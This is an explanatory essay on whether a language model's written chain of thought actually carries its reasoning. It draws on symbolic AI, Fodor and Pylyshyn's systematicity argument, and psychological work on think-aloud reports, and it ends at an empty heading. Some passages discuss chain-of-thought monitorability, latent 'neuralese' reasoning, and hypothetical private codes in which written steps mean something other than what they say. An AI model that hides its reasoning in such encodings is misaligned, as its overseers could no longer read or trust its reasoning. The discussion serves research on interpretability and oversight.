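# Can words carry thought? Verbal reasoning in language models and the lessons of symbolic AI

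## What it means for words to carry thought

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of human writing to predict how a text will continue, and it writes by adding one small piece at a time. Such models solve many more hard problems in mathematics and programming when they first write out intermediate steps. These steps usually read like a person's working, but that resemblance does not show that the text is the thinking itself. The builders of symbolic AI, the approach that dominated artificial intelligence from the 1950s to the 1980s, held a related view that thinking consists of manipulating discrete symbols step by step. They wrote programs made of explicit symbols and rules, which fell short in instructive ways. Whether words can carry a line of thought is therefore partly a question about how language models work, but it is also a much older question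 that psychologists have asked about people.

Suppose three cups stand in a row, with red on the left, green in the middle and blue on the right. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and middle again, then the middle and right again. A model that writes its steps when asked where the red cup is might produce four lines, "green, red, blue", then "green, blue, red", then "blue, green, red", then "blue, red, green", and correctly answer that the red cup is in the middle.

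The four lines could be the thinking itself, since each arrangement seems to come from the line above it plus one swap. They could also be a record of work that the model does internally and would have done anyway. Or they could be an aid, if writing gives the model extra room to compute and the particular words hardly matter. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) sorts current research into similar camps. Wang explains that the disagreement has lasted because asking a model to write its steps changes both the visible text and the amount of computation, so a better answer is evidence for more than one camp. Wang favors hidden computation as the default assumption, except for tasks that force a model to work through explicit intermediate steps. That conclusion concerns where most of the reasoning happens. The narrower question of what the written lines pass from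 one step to the next depends on how the model works.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and it begins by replacing each token of the text so far with its vector. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, probably around a hundred in the largest models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. The input end of the stack is called the bottom and the output end is called the top. At every layer, each position in the text has its own vector, called its hidden state.

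A layer updates the hidden states in two stages, which Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, set out in a pair of equations. The first stage is attention: each position draws on the hidden states of earlier positions, giving more weight to the ones that bear on it. In the second stage a small network transforms the result at each position separately. If $x_t^l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$ at position $t$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

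$$z_t^l = \mathrm{Attn}(x_t^l, \{x_1^l, \dots, x_{t-1}^l\}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = \mathrm{FF}(z_t^l).$$

At the top of the stack, the model turns the hidden state of the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one token according to those probabilities. One run from bottom to top is called a forward pass. The program adds the token to the end of the text, and the next forward pass takes the longer text as input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ passes, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, and $\oplus$ attaches the new token to the end. Because each pass adds only one token, a line about the cups takes several passes.

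### Two routes from earlier work to later work

Attention lets later positions use work the model has already done at earlier ones. While producing the second line about the cups, the model can read the hidden states at the positions of the first line, or of the swaps in the question, and those states may contain results that aren't stated in the text. As the equations show, though, everything that goes into $x_t^{l+1}$ from earlier positions comes from layer $l$. A result that first appears in the output of layer 40 is therefore available only to layer 41 and above, at that position and every later one, so layer 10 can't read it at any position.

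In a standard transformer, only the sampled token goes from the top of the stack back to the bottom, where all the layers can work on it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the positions of a text side by side with the layers stacked above them. A path through the hidden states can go up or to the right, and only a path through the text can come back down. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text at some point, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

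Fan and colleagues had already shown what happens when a model runs out of layers, using a task similar to the cups. An agent moves around a small grid by stepping forward and turning, and the model has to work out the agent's location from its past actions. Over sequences of 100 actions, a standard transformer reached 68% accuracy. A modified version, in which every layer could read a blend of all the layers' hidden states from earlier positions in the sequence, reached 100%. Their explanation is that a hidden state can store the agent's location, but each update moves that information up one layer. They remark that a person would write the location down and keep changing it. On a harder task, following three variables through 100 lines of a program, the standard model scored 33.7%, and doubling its layers from four to eight raised this only to 47.4%.

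These models were tiny by present standards. A large model with a hundred layers may be able to track four swaps and name the red cup's position without writing anything. It may also learn to combine swaps in groups instead of following them one at a time, which uses fewer layers. The restriction proves that some of the reasoning must go through the text when a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can perform. For problems within that limit, it doesn't by itself show whether the model uses what it writes.

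Levy and colleagues make a claim that sounds stronger, that the tokens are the sole carrier of information between passes. This is compatible with the attention route, through which the model uses vectors computed at earlier positions. In practice the software saves some of these vectors in a key-value cache, but only to avoid recomputing them, because rerunning the model on the same tokens would rebuild the cache exactly. The tokens are therefore enough to restore any information that survives between passes. The model can still build on earlier results that were never written out as tokens, but only in layers above the ones that produced them.

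All this holds for the standard design, but engineers can also feed hidden states back to lower layers without turning them into words. This is one form of what researchers call latent reasoning, and some current models may already do a little of it. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a press report, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs the same layers more than once within a pass. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, and replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

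### Three conditions for a faithful carrier

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues got large models to write a chain of thought by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, one model beat all earlier results on a standard set of math word problems. With the o1 model, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), developers moved from prompting to training. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, to teach models to use their chain of thought well. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

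A carrier of thought is anything that holds the result of one step of thinking and passes it to the next. Hidden states and marks on paper can both do this. Levy and colleagues offer an analogy for the case where the marks have to do it alone. A person in a room is solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person loses all memory of what has happened since entering the room, and in each interval the person may add one word to the board. The person would have to write down intermediate results, but might do several sums mentally before writing one of them down, and might use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread. An observer who tries to follow the thinking by reading the board relies on three conditions, here called completeness, use and shared meaning.

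Completeness means that the text holds everything the next step needs. This is the only condition that fails if the model writes just the colour of the left-hand cup after each swap, uses that word as a reader would, and gets the other two colours from unwritten work. In a trivial sense a transformer always meets the condition, because the whole text, including the question, determines what the next pass will compute. The useful question is whether the next step can start from the written result or has to recover something that was never written. Levy and colleagues give an example using the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of the ones before it, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. They imagine a procedure that works out two of the numbers at a time and writes only the second. It still gets the right answer,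 but at every step it must recompute the numbers it left out.

A model uses its written text if later steps depend on it. A model could write all four arrangements of the cups correctly and still work out its answer in its hidden states from the list of swaps in the question. Altering the written lines would then leave the answer unchanged, and experimenters test for this.

Shared meaning requires later steps to depend on the text through the meaning a reader would take from it, so it presupposes that the text is used. This requirement fails if the model consistently writes "red" for blue, "blue" for green and "green" for red, relies on those lines, and decodes them before it answers. In the Catalan case, Levy and colleagues imagine a procedure that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well.

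An example like this shows that a private code is possible, but it doesn't show that language models have one. There is reason to expect that they mostly don't, because models learn from human writing before any other training and so tend to use words as people do, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Later training is less reassuring, because when developers reward only the final answer, the reward doesn't favour steps that a person can read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning of R1-Zero, an early version of the model, was hard to read and mixed languages, and its developers then trained for consistent language. Text that switches between English and Chinese is harder to read, but a bilingual reader may still find that its words have their usual meanings.

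The ordinary Catalan sequence meets all three conditions. Each new number can be calculated from the earlier ones alone, depends on them, and depends on them as the numbers they appear to be. Yet nobody could be certain of the rule from reading the numbers. Levy and colleagues take this as a reason to stop reading a chain of thought as an explanation and to study it as the state of a computation. They seem right that it isn't an explanation, because a carrier leaves out the work inside each step, just as a pupil's long division leaves out how the pupil knows that seven eights are fifty-six. Researchers call the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer its faithfulness, and a text can be far from completely faithful while still carrying every result from step to step. That doesn't make it a poor thing to read. If the three conditions hold for the cups,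 the written arrangements are what passes from one swap to the next, and it is fair to call them part of the thinking. If later steps don't depend on them, they are at best a record, and if later steps benefit from them for some reason other than their meaning, they are an aid.

### Discrete, symbolic and in natural language

Words have several properties that might help or hinder them as carriers of thought, and it is easy to credit one property with the effects of another. A carrier is discrete if each of its items belongs to exactly one of a fixed set of types, with nothing in between. Tokens are discrete, whereas small changes in a hidden state's numbers can gradually turn it into another hidden state. A carrier is symbolic, in the sense that mattered to symbolic AI, if its items stand for things and explicit rules operate on them according to their form, as the rules of algebra operate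 on letters. The physical symbol system hypothesis, the founding claim of symbolic AI, is about symbols in this sense. Natural language is the language that people speak and write, including its ambiguity and dependence on context.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) had to settle cases that show these differences when they decided, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which of a model's outputs should count as readable steps. Program code is discrete and symbolic, but it counts as natural language only under a very permissive definition, such as theirs. Some researchers give a model new tokens with no prior meaning and let training find a use for them. These tokens are as discrete as English words, but they belong to no human language and nobody has defined what they stand for. Other methods add together the vectors of several candidate words and feed the sum back into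 the model. The sum is generally not a word, and the possible sums don't form a fixed list of types. When a model feeds back its own hidden state, that state is not discrete, symbolic or natural language.

Sheffield and colleagues judge whether a model's output is rooted in natural language by its origin. A chain of thought that training has garbled still counts, as long as the model first learned its tokens from human-readable material and nobody has since changed the kind of data those tokens represent. They chose this rule so that a developer could apply it before training a model. They accept that it does not guarantee legible text, so a chain of thought can consist entirely of English words and still lack shared meaning.

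A chain of thought in English consists of discrete tokens, but it is only partly symbolic. In a puzzle about swapping cups, the words "green, red, blue" can stand for cups in a row, much as symbols would in a classical program. But no programmer wrote a rule for swapping cups. The model produces the next line through arithmetic on vectors, using numbers it learned in training. Objections to hand-written rules may therefore not apply to language models, but objections to squeezing thought into discrete items could apply every time a model writes a token.

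## The hypothesis that thinking is symbol manipulation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated the founding claim of symbolic AI in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976): "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Since the mid-1950s, they had been writing programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. They offered the claim as a scientific hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and compared it to the doctrine that all living things are made of cells.

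Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can combine with other symbols into larger structures called expressions. A symbol system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, and an expression lasts until some process changes it. A machine that shuffled meaningless marks could do this much, so Newell and Simon also require what they call designation. An expression designates an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process.

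The hypothesis makes two claims. The necessity claim is that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. The sufficiency claim is that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon use "general intelligence" to mean intelligence of the same scope as people's, which allows a system to act in any real situation in ways that suit its ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

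A working program is evidence that symbol manipulation is sufficient for thinking in that program's domain, and by 1976 dozens of such programs existed, for chess, scheduling, vision and much else. Evidence that symbol manipulation is necessary had to come from people. Newell and Simon relied on programs that reproduced human problem solving, some of them based on what people said while thinking aloud. They also cited the lack of a specific competing theory as support. That argument no longer works, because neural networks are now a specific competitor with many successes.

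The hypothesis is only interesting if the symbols are found at the level where a system represents things such as cups and colours. The necessity claim therefore can't be defended on the grounds that neural networks run on digital computers, which closely resemble physical symbol systems. If that were enough, nothing a computer did could count against the claim.

### A proof by the Logic Theorist

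Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It proved theorems in the logic of "not", "or" and "if … then", and one of its short proofs shows what a symbolic step is. The theorem is

$$(p \to \neg p) \to \neg p,$$

which means that if a statement implies its own falsehood, then it is false. The program has a stock of axioms, including $(A \lor A) \to A$: if "A or A" is true, then A is true. It also has a definition that lets it write $\neg X \lor Y$ as $X \to Y$, and the reverse.

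The program looks for an axiom that it can turn into the theorem. The axiom above has $A$ on the right of its main arrow, where the theorem has $\neg p$, so the program substitutes $\neg p$ for $A$ throughout:

$$(\neg p \lor \neg p) \to \neg p.$$

Only the left-hand side still differs from the theorem, because it has "or" where the theorem has an arrow. The definition allows the program to replace $\neg p \lor \neg p$ with $p \to \neg p$. The result matches the theorem symbol for symbol, which completes the proof. The General Problem Solver, a later program by the same team, generalized this kind of step into a method they called means-ends analysis. The program compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it.

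Neither step in the proof requires knowing what $p$ means. It could stand for "the red cup is on the left" or for a claim about prime numbers, and the program would do the same thing. The program reaches true conclusions because logicians chose rules that never lead from truth to falsehood. The middle line of the proof is also a faithful carrier of the reasoning, almost by construction. The second step depends on that line and needs nothing else from the first step, and it operates on the same "or" that a logician would read there.

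### Fodor's inner language

The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this picture into a theory of the human mind in his book *The Language of Thought* (1975). In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates two ideas that Fodor's book joins. The first is that thoughts are structured like sentences. The thought that Biden is president combines a part that stands for Biden with a part that stands for being president, and each part can turn up in other thoughts. The second is that thinking is computation on these structures, in which the smallest meaningful parts are also the smallest items the computation handles. The Logic Theorist fits both ideas. Chalmers accepts the first, and believes most of his colleagues do too, but he rejects the second.

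In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defend both ideas against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. They compare two simple machines that can infer A from "A and B". The first writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. P can be however complicated, so the machine derives (A∨B∨C) from (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F). The second is a network in which a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A".

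The tape machine and the network both get the right answer, but only the tape machine uses the structure of what it has written. On the tape, the expression for A is a piece of the expression for A&B, and the rule works by detaching it. In the network, the label "A&B" contains an A, but the node it labels has no meaningful parts, so swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that both machines involve a language, but that only the tape machine uses it as a medium of computation.

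A chain of thought serves as a Turing machine's tape if the model uses it to work out later steps; otherwise, it is closer to a set of labels.

Fodor and Pylyshyn place the symbols in the head, in a language that is not English. They think animals without language also have structured thoughts, so the inner language can't be one that people speak. In their account, people use English to express thoughts they have in the inner language. Whether the theory is true therefore doesn't determine how well English carries thought. If it is true, English could still be a poor carrier, since a lot might be lost in putting the inner expressions into words. If it is false, a system with nothing like a language inside it might still reason well by writing down each result in English and reading it back. The arguments for and against inner symbols matter here because they explain what structure does for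 thought, but we can't use them to settle what written sentences do for it.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument for inner symbols starts from a regularity in what people are able to think. With Mary in place of the unnamed girl in their example, it goes like this:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
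3. If both thoughts consist of the same reusable parts in different positions, the regularity follows.
4. If a network's representations have no such parts, nothing about the network would lead anyone to expect the regularity.
5. So human thoughts have reusable parts, and the mind is not a network of that kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call this regularity systematicity, and they illustrate it by imagining someone who learns English by memorising a huge phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has gaps like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn are prepared to bet that animals don't either. If you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can probably teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They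 accept that this is an empirical question and allow for exceptions where an animal responds to something as a whole, such as a predator's shape.

The explanation in terms of parts also assumes that a part means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is sound only if "slower than" means the same in both premises. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, had objected that meanings shift with context, so that "coffee" means something slightly different in "can with coffee" and "tree with coffee". He suggested that the different uses of a symbol share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had yet described a kind of resemblance that would guarantee the inference about turtles. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who gives up on fixed meanings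 altogether, but it doesn't show that all meanings are fixed. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that the assumption fails for idioms such as "kick the bucket", and that it is uncertain how far it holds for English.

Their case against networks is easiest to see with a network that has one feature for "John as the lover" and another for "Mary as the one he loves". These features are no more related to "John as the one she loves" than to "has a handle". Nothing in the network's design prevents it from having the two features it needs for the thought that John loves Mary while lacking the two it needs for the thought that Mary loves John. A system that builds both thoughts from the same parts could hardly have one without the other.

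The weakest step in the argument is the inference that thinking is symbol manipulation because symbol manipulation would explain what we observe. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that there don't seem to be any other explanations. That was reasonable for networks whose features had no internal structure, but the argument could be challenged by showing that a network has the right kind of structure or can acquire it.

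### Putting structure into a vector

*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) sets out the dilemma they posed for connectionists. If a network's representations have no structure, the network only associates one thing with another, which won't account for much of human thinking. If they do have structure, the network is only a way of building a symbol system out of neurons, and it adds nothing to the psychological theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations, so whether thoughts have structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

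Smolensky's own attempt, published in 1990, is the basis of *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. The paper explains the problem he was trying to solve. If a network represents a sentence by adding together the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. Smolensky's solution is to combine each item, which he calls a filler, with a vector for its position, which he calls its role, before adding.

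A toy version needs only a few small numbers. Let John be 3 and Mary be 1. Let the role of lover be the vector $[1, 1]$ and the role of beloved be $[1, -1]$, and leave out the verb. Multiplying each person by the role and adding the results gives

$$\text{John loves Mary}: \quad 3\,[1,1] + 1\,[1,-1] = [4,2],$$

$$\text{Mary loves John}: \quad 1\,[1,1] + 3\,[1,-1] = [4,-2].$$

Half the sum of the two numbers gives the lover, and half their difference gives the beloved. For $[4,2]$ these are 3 and 1, so John loves Mary. For $[4,-2]$ they are 1 and 3, so Mary loves John. In realistic cases the fillers are also vectors, and multiplying a filler $f$ by a role $r$ gives a grid of numbers called their tensor product, $f \otimes r$. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these grids, $\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$.

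Both thoughts are now built from the same parts, so a system that encodes one this way has what it needs to encode the other. But $[4,2]$ doesn't contain John in the way that "A&B" contains A. Neither the 4 nor the 2 stands for him, and he is there only in the sense that simple arithmetic can recover him.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that this is still a symbol system, built in an unusual way. Chalmers thinks that is false, or at best misleading. One algorithm implements another when it does the same thing in finer detail, and he doesn't believe that neural networks do this with symbolic algorithms. They can put vectors together and take them apart as a symbol system would, but these operations are a tiny subset of what they can do. A network can also transform a whole vector without first extracting its parts, and he thinks such operations probably account for much of what networks can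 do. He suggests that large language models may combine structured representation with computation that isn't symbolic. His evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from the general success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

### Hinton's thought vectors

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the hypothesis much more strongly. In the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he writes that a thought "is not anything like a symbolic expression" and is instead "a big neural activity pattern". He says people refer to the pattern with a string of words that would cause it, or that it would cause, but the words are quite different from the pattern itself. He adds that sentences "are not even the shadows of thoughts".

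Hinton's example is machine translation, which seems ideal for symbolic AI because its inputs and outputs are sentences and linguists already know many of the rules. The neural approach instead converts the source sentence into a large pattern of activity, which Hinton calls a thought vector. This pattern belongs to no particular language, and the system then converts it into a sentence in the target language.

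*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) argues that vectors have an advantage over symbols. In the approach inspired by logic, a symbol has no meaningful internal structure, and its meaning comes from its relations to other symbols. In a neural network, Tuesday and Thursday can have very similar vectors, and similar vectors have similar effects on whatever comes next, so much of what the network learns about Tuesday automatically applies to Thursday. The paper suggests that people mostly think by this kind of intuitive analogy, and that step-by-step logical reasoning developed much later.

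Successful translation is good evidence that a vector can hold what a sentence means. It is much weaker evidence about whether sentences can hold the results of thinking, because this kind of translation system goes from words to a vector and back only once. A language model that writes out its reasoning does this for every token, and each time its input includes the words it has already written. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that deep learning was still in its infancy on tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps. Much of the progress on such tasks since 2021 has come from models that write the steps down. Even if Hinton is right about what happens between one word and the next, the written words may still be essential to reasoning that takes a hundred steps.

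In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023), Silver and Mitchell propose that symbols describe thought but are not its building blocks. They write that reading the word "peach" first produces brain activity that encodes the word, then activity that encodes the fruit. Seeing a peach leads more directly to the second kind. In their view, symbols let people explain their thinking to themselves and others, and constrain what people infer and learn. They also conjecture that using such symbols to communicate with oneself became key to human intelligence. Their view is a hypothesis, and it is hard to say exactly what would refute it. But if symbols constrain what people infer next, they carry some thought, even if most thinking happens without them.

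### Looking for symbols inside networks

People combine familiar ideas into new ones and learn quickly, and for a long time these abilities were some of the strongest evidence that human minds use symbols. Neural networks now do similar things, so this behaviour is weaker evidence of symbols than it was. But networks usually learn from data generated by symbolic systems, such as language and computer code, so symbols may still have shaped the problems they learn to solve. A network may also behave as if it had symbols because it has learned to build them. Its behaviour alone can't rule this out, so some researchers have started to examine networks' hidden states.

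Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on puzzles with arbitrary tokens. Each puzzle gives an example sequence in the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of another sequence, and the model has to supply the third. For example, if the puzzle gives "tok13 tok49 tok49" and then "tok7 tok2", the answer is "tok2". Yang and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied similar puzzles in language models already trained in the ordinary way, and found a circuit that converts tokens into abstract variables, reasons over the variables, and converts the result back into tokens.

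In their own models, Li and Webb found that some attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) did the first of these jobs. These heads linked the third token of the example to whichever earlier token matched it. Their output was much the same for all examples of the same pattern, regardless of the tokens used.

To check that the models relied on abstract variables, Li and Webb changed the hidden states and left the text alone. They averaged the hidden states at the third token over many ABA examples and did the same for ABB. Then, on a new ABA puzzle, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB one. A model that works from an abstract variable should answer as though the example had followed ABB. They call the share of puzzles on which this happens the flip rate.

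The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were. It rose from near zero with 200 different training examples to 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it was 5% for models that had two patterns to learn and 95% for those that had ten. In another test, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. These models still scored close to 100% on new puzzles of the same sort, but their flip rate was near zero, compared with 98% for models that had seen every token in both roles. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, only models with a small vocabulary failed.

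A model that can handle a token only in its usual role resembles the mind Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible, one that can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. They were right that a network's design doesn't prevent such gaps, but they didn't anticipate that varied data can close them. The result didn't depend on the transformer, since signs of abstract variables also appeared in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention. A connectionist can now answer that people think systematically because their experience is varied enough. Nobody has shown that this explanation is right, but it is the kind of alternative Fodor and Pylyshyn said was missing.

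McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks use Smolensky's role-and-filler code without being designed to. They fitted a formula of that form to a network's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The networks' behaviour stayed largely the same, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven large language models. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, this held for tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

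McCoy and colleagues could also edit a sentence by changing its vector. In the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of describing the subject to that of describing the object, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Another test addresses the complaint about separate features for "John as the lover" and "John as the one she loves". They fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. That would be very surprising if the network had an unrelated code for each combination of word and role.

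For language models, these results are good evidence for Fodor's claim that thoughts have structure, but weaker evidence for his claim about computation. Putting the formula's vectors into a network shows that the rest of the network, which is unchanged, can work with structured input, but it may not follow symbolic rules. Li and Webb come nearer to showing a rule at work. After their models identify the pattern, the models rotate the vectors for the A and B tokens in one case and not in the other, so that the right token becomes the output. The operation works on the A and B roles, whichever tokens fill them. But these are small models on an artificial task, and they complete the puzzle differently from the circuit that Yang and colleagues found in larger models.

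In Li and Webb's puzzles, no token stands for A or B, and the model never writes "the pattern is ABB". The variables exist only in its hidden states. The ability to represent variables this way could make written steps more useful, because a model can use a line such as "green, red, blue" as a description of the cups only if it can tell which colour fills which position. It could also make written steps less necessary, because a model that can track colours and positions in its hidden states may not need to write the line until the task takes more sequential steps than its layers can perform.

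## Whether human thought runs in words

Newell and Simon couldn't look inside a brain the way researchers now look inside a neural network, so they asked volunteers to say aloud whatever came to mind while working on a puzzle or a logic problem. From each transcript, which psychologists call a protocol, they inferred what the volunteer knew at every point. They then tried to write a program that went through the same steps.

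They needed this kind of evidence because their theories were programs. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory to predict how well someone would do on a task and explain which processes the person used and what mechanisms carried them out. Two programs can reach the same answer in a similar time by different routes, and a record of the intermediate steps helps to tell which program works more like the person.

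Many psychologists distrusted such records. Behaviourism had discredited introspection, and researchers tended to treat what people said while working on a problem as a source of ideas rather than as evidence. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, pointed out that the same researchers relied on other things people said. When a volunteer stated the solution to a problem, for example, nobody doubted that the volunteer had found it. Ericsson and Simon wanted to treat remarks made before the solution as behaviour that a theory must explain, without assuming that the remarks describe the mind accurately. People can say they used subgoals when they didn't, but if someone names a particular subgoal unprompted and it fits the moves they made, the remark is hard to explain unless they had that subgoal in mind.

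### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon's theory depends on short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. People can report what is in this store and some of what has recently left it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally might at various points have in mind a 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the answer, 765, and could report any of them. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so there is no intermediate step to report. Recognising a face likewise leaves only the result to report. Practice also leaves people with less to report, because steps that a beginner has to attend to become automatic.

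The theory distinguishes three kinds of report by how much extra work they require:

- **Speaking what is already in words.** This should neither change the thinking nor slow it down.
- **Putting something else into words**, such as a visual image. This takes time, and the report may be incomplete, but the thinking should follow much the same course.
- **Explaining one's reasons**, or picking out only a certain kind of information. This may require people to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, so it can change the thinking.

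Several experiments that Ericsson and Simon review fit these predictions. In 1973, Karpf gave people pairs of letters that differed in size, colour and other features, and asked them to work out which feature mattered. The 40 who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while looking for logic proofs with 64 who had worked silently on the same problems at Yale. Both groups tried much the same steps, including the dead ends, and found the proofs about equally often.

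Asking people for reasons, by contrast, improved their performance. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. People who had to give a reason for each move during training later solved a harder version faster and in fewer moves. A follow-up by Wilder and Harvey found that giving the reasons silently also reduced the number of moves, so the benefit did not depend on speaking aloud.

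What people say during a task can also match their behaviour very closely. Dulany and O'Connell (1963) found that people sorting cards put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They were repeating an earlier study that had seemed to show that people's actions didn't match what they said.

The comparison with silent groups makes these transcripts more trustworthy, but it also suggests that, by the test of use, the spoken words are mostly a record. If silent people solve the same problems by the same routes, then the later steps of people who think aloud probably don't depend on what they say. But the silent people may have been talking to themselves in their heads, and the first kind of report assumes that some of what people attend to is already in words.

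The record also has gaps, because people often stop talking when a problem becomes difficult, and chess grandmasters tend not to mention information that leads them straight to a move. What people do put into words may not be meant for others. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Werner and Kaplan showing that descriptions people produce for their own later use are compact and full of private references. Making them understandable to someone else takes further thought. People can therefore write notes that others don't understand without intending to hide anything.

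### Asking people for causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, took a much less favourable view of verbal reports, arguing that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. Their best-known evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey, in which they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

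Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked why they made a choice work out what would plausibly have caused it. Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost the same pattern of effects. Those who had read it in place seem to have known no more about its effect than those who hadn't.

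Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to these studies. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. People may also have been right that some other factor mattered more.

Ericsson and Simon replied that such studies ask for information people never attended to, so people have to infer an answer instead of remembering one. In many of the studies, the cause shows up only when researchers compare groups, and participants cannot remember a comparison they never made. Likewise, the effect of position on the choice of stockings showed up only across many shoppers, and a shopper who had attended only to the feel of the fabric would have had nothing about position to recall. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar objection from philosophy, arguing that sceptics have confused introspecting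 on a decision process with identifying its psychological causes.

This is a good defence of thinking aloud, but if every failed report counts as a sign that the person wasn't attending to the information, no failure can count against the theory. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed contain little evidence about what people attended to. The theory is more convincing where it predicts in advance when reports should disappear. In an experiment by Dean and Martin (1966), people learned pairs of items that they could connect through an item from an earlier list. Most people reported using at least one such connection, but a group that practised for ten more trials after mastering the list reported fewer, as the theory predicts for steps that have become automatic.

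The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. They deny that people can observe the processes that produce those results. Someone multiplying two numbers can report an intermediate result such as 315, but a shopper can't report that an item's position at the right-hand end of a table influenced their choice. A transcript can therefore record intermediate results well but omit what influenced the person. Researchers have found the same omission in language models.

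### Thinking after the loss of language

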